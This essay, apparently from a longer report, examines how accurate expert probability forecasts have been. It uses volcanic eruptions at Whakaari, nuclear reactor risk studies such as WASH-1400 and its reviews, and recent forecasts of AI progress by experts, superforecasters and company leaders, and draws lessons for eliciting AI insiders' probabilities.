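The forecast was higher than the volcano's record alone would have suggested. Six eruptions in just under nine years imply a probability of about 5% for any four-week period. But even if eruptions occur independently, that record is compatible with true four-week probabilities from about 2% to 11%. The estimate also depends on what counts as an eruption, since a longer record that left out smaller eruptions gave only about 2% a month.

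Because the eruption happened, the team's forecast scored better than the long-run rate. The logarithmic penalty was 2.5 for the 8% estimate and 2.0 for the 14% estimate, compared with 3.0 for the 5% rate. But one eruption can't show whether 8% was right. An eruption is only 1.6 times as likely under an 8% forecast as under a 5% one, so this one is weak evidence that the team had information beyond the historical record. Nor does it prove that the team should have said 80%, since a forecaster who said 80% every month would have scored well that December but badly in most other months.

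Only a long series of forecasts could settle the matter. The team usually makes new estimates every one to three months while a volcano is restless, so collecting 100 would take 8 to 25 years.

The eruption shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Instruments recorded a strong burst of tremor about sixteen hours beforehand, when the team's latest probability was a week old. Researchers later trained a computer model on the volcano's other eruptions and tested it on the data from December. In the days before the eruption, the model gave a 2–4% chance of an eruption in each 48-hour period, which was higher than the team's equivalent of 0.6–1.1% but still low.

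The same low probability can also mean different risks for different people. If the team's figures were right, a tourist who spent one hour on the island had a chance of between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 4,500 of being there when it erupted. A tour company that took people there every day would have faced much more of the 8–14% risk.

### Whakaari after the eruption

Two days after the eruption, the team began forecasting every day whether another explosive eruption would reach beyond the vent within 24 hours. The lower end of its range was 40% on 11 December. Deligne (2019), in *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*, reported 50–60% on 12 December, and by 15 December the range was 30–45%. GeoNet described the risk as about 100 times higher than in early December. (Its updates appear to swap the periods for two of the earlier forecasts, listing 13 weeks for 2 December. The hundredfold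 increase fits four weeks.)

No second explosive eruption came. From 2 to 18 December, the team's total logarithmic penalty was twice that of the long-run rate using the lower end of each range, and two and a half times using the upper end. Almost all of the extra penalty came from the forecasts after the first eruption.

The team may have been unlucky. Each day's forecast took the previous quiet days into account, so we can multiply the daily chances of the volcano staying quiet. Using the lower ends of the ranges for 11 to 15 December, and 40% for the two days in the middle, the chance of five quiet days was 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 8%. Using the upper ends, it was about 1%. This counts against the forecasts, but it is a single episode.

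The long-run rate is also too easy a benchmark to beat in the days after an eruption, since one explosion can lead to another. One of the volcano's last four eruptive periods had included follow-on eruptions, with two in eight days, which implies a 22% chance per day during such a sequence. Multiplying by the one-in-four chance of being in such a sequence gives 5.5% per day, far above the long-run rate of 0.2% but far below the team's 30–60%.

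The scientists did have evidence that the danger was unusually high. Tremor was extremely strong for about four days, steam and mud were jetting from the vent, and the team concluded that magma was releasing gas at shallow depth. In January, observers confirmed lava in the vent. The team seems to have been right that magma was rising, but too confident that it would cause another explosion.

They were also unused to forecasting a single day during an emergency, because their earlier forecasts had covered weeks or months at a restless volcano. Their answers helped determine the risk to people recovering the dead, which gave the scientists a strong reason to err on the side of caution, whether or not they realised it.

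### Three different errors

People might call all of these failures overconfidence, but the results from volcanoes point to at least three problems that need different corrections.

The poor seed scores at Piton de la Fournaise are the best evidence here that experts' ranges are too narrow, although consistently guessing too high or too low can also lower a calibration score. The Whakaari forecasts can't show whether ranges are too narrow, because their upper and lower figures describe disagreement among scientists, and no true value will ever be observed to compare with them.

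Experts can also overestimate the probability of rare events. In December 2015, years before the disaster at Whakaari (White Island), eleven experts estimated 120 conditional probabilities for a model of the volcano. In *Forecasting volcanic eruptions on White Island in the next month*, Christophersen (2017) found that the resulting monthly eruption probabilities seemed higher than the observed frequency, perhaps because small probabilities are hard to estimate.

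The problem may be partly due to the model. *Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting*, the published study of the workshop, reports that the experts were worried that each variable could take only two values. The researchers also lacked the resources to write seed questions, so they weighted all the experts equally and couldn't check whether some were overestimating more than others.

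If experts were reacting to a recent disaster, their probabilities would jump by more than the new evidence justified. The forecasts after 9 December fit that pattern, but an honest misreading of the tremor would have produced it too. To tell the two apart, researchers would need forecasts from a period when the instruments showed similar activity but nobody had died. In the meantime, analysts can ask separately for a best estimate and a cautious planning figure, so that experts can express their fear of another tragedy in the planning figure instead of the best estimate.

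Correcting forecasts for overconfidence can make them less accurate if the experts already overestimate rare events. For example, an analyst who has heard that experts are overconfident might move a 2% forecast toward 50%, to 5%, when the true figure is 1%.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Volcanologists can count past eruptions. Even at Whakaari, where the record was short, six eruptions gave the team a starting point and a benchmark. Forecasting can be much easier when a volcano repeats an earlier pattern. In 2000, scientists in Iceland recognised the pattern of ground strain that had preceded Mount Hekla's 1991 eruption. They told the national radio service that the volcano would erupt in twenty minutes, and it erupted within two minutes of the expected time.

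Companies have no past cases of AI fully automating their research, so they have no long-run rate for correcting an insider who says 40%, and no obvious reference forecast for a skill score. The closest substitute is to test staff on more ordinary questions. Before each new model, a company could collect staff forecasts of its test scores, then check whether they were more accurate than a simple continuation of the trend. If they weren't, the company would have less reason to trust the staff's judgement about rarer events.

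Eruption forecasts are also easier to check than forecasts of dangerous capabilities. A volcanologist who gives a 5% chance of an eruption within four weeks will know by the end of that time whether one occurred, but an insider who gives a 5% chance that a model can help build a weapon may never find out whether it can, because the capability can stay hidden.

The Montserrat rule that a forecast expires at the next significant event is easier to transfer to AI companies, where that event might be a new checkpoint, a better scaffold or a surprising test result. Staff should then give a new probability, even if their previous forecast was meant to cover another three weeks.

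## Expert probabilities in nuclear safety

Nuclear reactors melt down too rarely for forecasters to learn from their mistakes the way volcano forecasters do. When American engineers began estimating the chance of a meltdown in 1972, no US commercial plant of the kind they were studying had ever had one. By the time they finished, those plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That record shows only that a reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown is probably below 1.5%, by the same calculation used for the staff survey in which 0 of 16 dissented.

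Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident had failed. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that some experts refused to give any probability for a 1957 government report, because a number would suggest that the probability could be determined. In the 1960s, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident.

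### Building a probability from pumps and valves

Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the new study, which took sixty people three years and cost about $4 million. It appeared as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its document number, WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and shows what happens next depending on which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

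Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the core melts if both emergency pumps then fail. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, the chance of a melt by this route is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per year. But if the same mechanic has serviced both pumps badly, they may fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one pump's failure means a 10% chance that the other fails too, the melt becomes ten times as likely.

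The team combined many such routes to estimate a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way, or from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

Some of the study's inputs came from records of pumps, pipes and valves, and many came from judgement. Bedford and Cooke (2012) describe its data as based on "unstructured surveys of expert opinions". The experts judged individual steps, many of which resembled events they had dealt with at work, rather than guessing the chance of a meltdown directly. An insider who gives a probability that AI will automate research is usually judging the whole outcome at once.

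### The Lewis committee

Critics in Congress thought the summary made the study's conclusions look too certain, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the trees but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They thought a factor of five was too small but could not say what the right factor was.

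They also could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. The team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised the estimate, but it had handled common-cause failures badly, which may have lowered it.

The worst example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000, so if the failures are independent, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If one in every hundred single failures disables all three, the figure is 1 in a million. The team didn't know which model was right, so it multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root:

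√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion.

An ordinary average would have given a probability 500 times higher, about 1 in 2 million. For small probabilities, the team's formula is almost the same as averaging log-odds and just as sensitive to an absurdly low answer. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

Real reactors also provided some evidence. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found that the emergency shutdown system did not work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience. Allowing for how long such a fault would go unnoticed, the committee estimated that the system would fail about 6 in every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's estimate.

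The committee accepted subjective probabilities in principle, pointing out that the odds at a racetrack are subjective and agree remarkably well with the results. But bettors see thousands of races, and nobody had seen a rupture of the steel vessel that holds a commercial reactor's core. The committee wanted analysts to label such judgements clearly and treat any result that depended on them with extra caution. Where data were poor, it preferred an upper and lower bound to a single number. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience.

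The nuclear industry disputed part of the verdict. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compares the committee's review with earlier ones by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body. It argues that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it also estimates that the error bars were 13 times too small, which supports the committee's view of the uncertainty.

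### Counting the meltdowns

Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had paid too little attention to one of the study's most useful findings, that small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the risk. Six months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had not analysed that reactor design or foreseen that exact sequence, but it had been right about the type of accident.

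Its probability estimate looked less accurate. A rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied only a 3% chance of any meltdown in the 659 reactor-years that NRC staff had counted shortly before. At the top of the stated range, 1 in 4,000, the chance was 15%.

Reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, roughly a quarter of them in the United States. At 1 in 20,000, we would expect one meltdown. How badly the forecast did depends on what counts:

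| What counts | Meltdowns | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors only | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Every core melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 | 26% |

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, but one tsunami disabled them all, so counting them as independent failures exaggerates the evidence against the forecast by Rasmussen's team. For a town downwind, though, three meltdowns are worse than one. Chernobyl's Soviet design was unlike anything in the study, which is a good reason to exclude it when judging the team's forecast but not when judging the safety of nuclear power.

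Even Three Mile Island is debatable, because the fuel never left the reactor vessel, whereas according to the study's summary a molten core was expected to melt through the concrete floor eventually. A higher count could include the small experimental reactors whose fuel partly melted in the 1950s and 1960s. Written resolution criteria in 1975 would have settled most of these questions about which accidents count.

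Counting all five cores gives a rate of 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range. That is a tolerable result for a forecast made with almost no accidents to learn from. But the Reactor Safety Study said it was unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the risk. The Lewis committee had been unconvinced by its conclusion that earthquakes and fires contributed almost nothing, and an earthquake later set off the Fukushima accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, has similarly complained that later risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do.

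We also can't infer today's risk from the comparison. Plants fixed some of the weaknesses the study found, including a valve problem that contributed most to the risk at one type of reactor, and made further changes after each accident. If a forecast leads people to reduce a danger, a low accident count afterwards does not show that the forecast was too high.

### Choosing and training the experts

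The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and appeared in final form in 1990. It used experts differently from the previous study. It first identified the questions that mattered most to overall risk and that data could not answer, such as whether the concrete building around a reactor would withstand the pressure when a molten core broke through the reactor vessel. It then chose a panel for each subject from national laboratories, universities and industry, so that no single organisation's view would dominate.

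The experts practised giving probabilities and learned about common errors such as overconfidence. They had time to study the question and run calculations, and they presented their reasoning to one another before answering separately in interviews. The analysts wrote down each expert's reasons and asked the expert to check the record. They gave everyone's probabilities equal weight.

In June 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also formed a special committee of outsiders to examine the draft's methods and conclusions. According to Bartel, the final results were similar to those of WASH-1400 but showed the plants to be somewhat safer.

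NUREG-1150 made it much easier to see why an expert had said 10% rather than 1%. But it did not score the experts on seed questions, so nobody could tell from the study whether those who gave good reasons also gave accurate probabilities.

### Two earthquake studies of the same sites

Careful procedures can still produce very different answers. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (for the NRC) and EPRI (for the utilities) each estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Large earthquakes are rare there, so both relied heavily on experts. Livermore questioned specialists individually, while EPRI had earth scientists work through the evidence in teams.

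For many of the same sites, Livermore's mean estimate of the hazard was far higher, sometimes about ten times as high, but the medians were much closer. A large part of the gap between the means came from a few extreme answers, which can change a mean greatly while barely affecting the median. The answers of one of Livermore's five experts on how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance had an especially large effect.

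When Livermore went back to its experts in the early 1990s with better questions and more discussion, its estimates fell much closer to EPRI's, so the original gap probably wasn't just a matter of each side getting the answer its sponsor wanted. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out what had gone wrong. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis committee, chaired it. The committee concluded that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than scientific.

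Its 1997 guidance separates three roles that experts often confuse. A proponent argues for a particular theory. An evaluator weighs all the theories, including their own, and says how much support each deserves. An integrator combines the evaluations into one distribution and is responsible for the result. One person can be both proponent and evaluator, but must make clear which role they are in at any moment. For example, an engineer who has built an AI agent might argue as a proponent that it can replace a junior researcher, and later, as an evaluator, have to say how convincing a neutral colleague should find that argument.

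SSHAC also set out four levels of effort, so that a minor question would not need a huge study:

| Level | Who makes the assessment | How they learn other experts' views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator or small team | Reading the literature |
| 2 | An integrator or small team | Also contacting proponents and people who hold data |
| 3 | An integrator or small team | Also bringing them together to debate in workshops |
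| 4 | A panel of evaluators, whose views a facilitator combines | Workshops, followed by individual interviews |

The higher levels can take years, so a company facing a release decision could realistically manage Level 2 or a short version of Level 3.

At every SSHAC level, the aim is to represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold after seeing all the evidence. Cooke and Goossens rank this as the easiest kind of agreement to reach, because experts only have to accept a description of their disagreement. Agreeing on one distribution is harder, and agreeing on one number is harder still. The drawback is that if the profession is wrong, a faithful summary of its views will be wrong too, and the procedure does not require anyone to check the experts' accuracy with seed questions.

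### Scores on the European and American panels

In the 1990s, the NRC and the European Union did use seed questions. They convened joint panels to estimate what would happen after radioactive material escaped from a reactor. According to Cooke and Goossens, no other studies in their collection of 45 invested as much in training. The scores below are for calibration, where anything under 0.05 is usually a fail:

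| Subject | Experts | Seed questions | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Settling on the ground in dry weather | 8 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Washing out in rain | 7 | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Movement through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Uptake by animals | 7 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Doses inside the body | 8 | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
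| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The sponsors had chosen equal weights for the official results, partly to give each group with a stake an equal say, but equal weights failed on three of the seven subjects. Performance weights failed on only one, although they had the advantage of being tested on the same questions used to set them. The expert with the best overall score in each panel also failed on three subjects.

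A failing score can result from guesses that are consistently too low, as well as from ranges that are too narrow. For material settling in dry weather, thirteen of the fourteen true values lay above the equal-weight median, so the experts as a group had guessed too low. Raising their guesses would have helped more than widening their ranges, though both would have helped.

Cooke and Goossens could not explain the soil panel's failure and put it down to bad luck and having only four experts. Bad luck is not a very convincing explanation, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 10,000 tries. Perhaps the seed questions were too closely related.

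The institutes that had developed the computer models of radiation moving through soil, plants and animals could not supply the panels with anyone who could say how uncertain the models' internal coefficients were. Experts could estimate uncertainty only for things that could be measured, such as how much radioactive material a plant would absorb. AI companies may similarly find that the people who train a model can predict its test scores but cannot put a sensible range on an abstract quantity such as "research ability".

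### How narrow are experts' ranges?

Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed roughly five thousand 90% ranges from the collection that Cooke and his colleagues built, which includes the nuclear panels. Lin and Bier found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, and between experts within the same study, which supports giving some experts more weight than others. Overconfidence also seemed to differ between questions, but much of that difference may have been noise.

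Lin later reached a less encouraging conclusion. In *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, Lin and Wang (2008) used a measure that records how far off an answer is, not only whether it falls inside the range. Differences between experts were smaller than the random variation from questions and outcomes, so Lin and Wang expected only limited benefit from using seed questions to pick the best experts.

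*Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) cites research in which 90% ranges commonly contained only 40–60% of the true values. Training reduced overconfidence in the five studies the paper discusses, but never eliminated it. The paper therefore proposes correcting experts' answers afterwards. It uses seven experts' past answers about space debris to estimate how far a new expert's range should be stretched. A range of 400 to 500 with a median of 450 would become a range of 38 to 1,202 with a median of 417.

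That correction is probably too large for most purposes. Cooke and Goossens consider the same space-debris questions a poor choice, because the experts had no real knowledge of how the numbers varied from year to year. An old objection, from the statistician Leonard Savage, is that experts who suspect someone is adjusting their answers may adjust them first. For example, an insider who expects the analyst to double every probability can halve their own beforehand.

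### Nuclear war

Estimates of the chance of a reactor accident can eventually be checked against a record of accidents, but estimates of the chance of nuclear war may never have such a record. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist gave about a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave about 1%.

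If 2045 arrives without such a war, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. The decades since 1945 are also weak evidence. If the risk in each forecast is spread evenly over the years, the chance of having avoided such a war for the past 80 years is about 82% at the specialists' rate and 96% at the superforecasters'. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would now put the probability that the superforecasters are right at 54%.

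Officials' performance on other questions suggests caution about their confident estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes surveys of about 2,000 national security officials. When they gave statements a 90% chance of being true, the statements were true 58% of the time. The officials answered quickly and intuitively, without a formal procedure, and overconfidence about ordinary facts doesn't tell us whether someone's estimate of the probability of nuclear war is too high or too low. Superforecasters have better records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to a rare event twenty years away. A government would do better to plan for both a 1% and a 5% probability than to choose between them.

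### Letting outsiders follow the work

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it had refused to release an alarming update of its 1957 accident report. When a senator asked to see the update in 1970, the agency offered a new study instead, which became WASH-1400. Many opponents of nuclear power assumed from the start that the study was meant to reassure them. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 because of its conflicting duties, but opponents then distrusted the NRC as well.

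Better documentation would have answered some of the criticism. Lewis and colleagues called the study "inscrutable" because they found it very hard to follow a calculation from start to finish. Reviewers can't find an error in a number if they can't tell where it came from. An AI company's records should therefore also show how each probability was used to calculate the final figure, even if only outside reviewers see the confidential parts.

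The summary needed as much care as the calculations because it was the part that politicians and the public read. According to the summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people in a year as a meteor was. The committee thought the summary conveyed too little of the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of it. Newspapers reported that the agency had disowned the whole study, although the NRC still considered much of the work valuable. The NRC might have had less to retract if the summary had included wider error bounds in 1975.

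The Lewis committee was a better model of outside review than the comments on the original study. The NRC chose critics of WASH-1400, defenders of it and people who had done neither, and Lewis reported that the commissioners never tried to influence them. The committee was also frank about bad criticism, writing that a "peer comment" on reactor safety had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Faced with so much bad criticism, some NRC staff had developed what the committee called a siege mentality and stopped distinguishing good objections from bad ones. They were still defending the control-rod calculation three years after the study came out, even though giving it up would have been in their own interest.

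## How well AI experts and company staff have predicted AI

Forecasts about AI resolve much sooner than forecasts about meltdowns. Many made in 2025 have already come true or failed, so we can compare outside experts, superforecasters and the leaders of AI companies. Ordinary company staff are harder to judge because few of their forecasts are public.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

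LEAP, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of their forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score any model would achieve on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

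The miss is a little less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only fifteen problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each. Luck also pushes the answer up, because the question asks for the best score by any model. Suppose ten models each have a 20% chance of solving any given problem. Each model has only a 16% chance of solving five or more, but if their results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the ten does so. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, puts the top score at 53% by the end of 2025, and the best of those ten models would score that high only about 4% of the time.

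In spring 2026, the panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. About 84% of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months had occurred within 18 days.

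Panellists have been revising their views upwards, but slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, given nine months apart by the same 264 experts and superforecasters. On the rating scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters also expect models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years sooner than the experts do.

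The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, on the condition that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving is several years later.

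Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on small details of the question's wording. In the next wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

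### Virologists' tests and novices' hands

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

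The two probabilities also limit how likely the experts can have thought this was. The overall risk has to be at least the probability that AI matches the virologists by the assumed date, early 2026, multiplied by 1.5%. Anyone who gives 0.3% overall can therefore give that event a probability of at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. (The two medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough check.)

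The experts would have to answer again, knowing the result, before we could replace 0.3% with 1.5%. A model that passes the test years early may be more dangerous than they imagined, but they might also decide that the test was easier than they had thought, or less relevant to making a weapon.

A later experiment gives some reason for caution about the test. A nonprofit called Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly gave some of them access to language models as well as the internet. Before the results came in, 77 people forecast how many novices would complete all three core tasks, as Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe:

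| Median forecast of the success rate | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups of novices were equal in size, 5.2% is about four people, while the median forecaster expected about twenty. The virologists, who know this kind of work best, made the least accurate forecasts, but there were only seventeen of them, so the ranking is uncertain. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

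Experts in the same field underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test but overestimated how well novices using AI would do in a laboratory trial. An analyst who concluded from the test that biologists underestimate AI, and so raised their forecasts for the trial, would have made those forecasts less accurate. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help novices more.

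Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems a sensible change for one trial.

### Forecasting a company's risk ratings

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress in an online survey. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They did well on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But their forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 20 points too low, and they expected about half the revenue that the leading companies went on to earn.

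The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. These are among the few forecasts about dangerous capabilities that have resolved:

| Would OpenAI raise its rating? | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
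| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score on the three resolved questions is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, but these results give no evidence of skill either.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* attributes the error on weapons mainly to forecasters' doubts that a model could give non-experts meaningful help. Some forecasters had also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk. An insider might have known better how the company meant to apply its policy, but would not necessarily have been better at judging what the model could do.

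### Eighteen months of underestimates

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

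Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too slow. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted, but AI had scored 94% by September 2026. Todd attributes part of the error to not knowing whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and to guessing between the old trend and the new one. The other mistake was to think of progress as adding points rather than multiplying the score. A score of 2% that doubles every four months reaches 16% in a year, but it reaches only 8% if it gains two points every four months instead.

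The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who had raised every forecast about AI because AI was moving fast would have got the economic forecasts wrong.

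Todd's scoring is informal. Todd chose which predictions to include, and many of the leaders' predictions can't be given a Brier score because they came without probabilities. The outcomes are also closely related, since one burst of progress raised mathematics scores, programming scores and company revenue together. Being right about all three may therefore be little more impressive than being right about one.

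*AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, has held up better than most forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events are moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, a development it predicted within 12 months would take about 13 to 17 months.

### Company leaders' failed predictions

Todd judges company leaders more favorably than their best-known predictions would suggest. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judges the first false "in the relevant sense" and the second mostly false. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*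 (2026), also counts as a miss OpenAI chief Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site lists only five settled predictions, four of them misses, and chose them for being attention-grabbing, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about leaders in general.

A prediction that misses its deadline can still be useful for planning. Taylor records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so McLau's Brier score was 0.36, while a prediction of 1% would have scored almost zero (lower is better). But AI seems to have solved one only nine months after the deadline. If so, a company that had planned for 2025 would have been ready slightly early, while one that had relied on the researchers' median of 2054 would have been 28 years late. Scores on yes-or-no questions don't reflect this difference,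 which is another reason to ask insiders for a date as well as a probability.

Amodei's prediction was also vaguely worded. The AI-written share of Anthropic's own code has since passed 90%, but "the code" in his prediction could have meant everyone's. Taylor also doesn't think counting lines is the right measure.

The predictions people remember are a biased sample. Taylor points out that people who make striking claims about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. Suppose twenty company leaders forecast the date of some event, and their forecasts follow a bell curve centred on the true date with a standard deviation of one year. The group is unbiased, but if newspapers quote only the earliest date, that date will be 1.9 years too early on average.

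In March 2025, Anthropic officially told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This forecast will soon face a major test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says that Anthropic is, to Redwood's knowledge, the only AI company with an official timeline, and expresses scepticism about it. AI's recent results in mathematics support the forecast, but mathematics is only one discipline, and nobody has settled who will judge whether AI has met the standard in the others.

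### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The errors described so far are mostly about the future, but people can also be wrong about what AI is doing for them today, even right after spending hours using it.

The best evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they had known for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the toss, extra work generated by AI couldn't make them look more productive.

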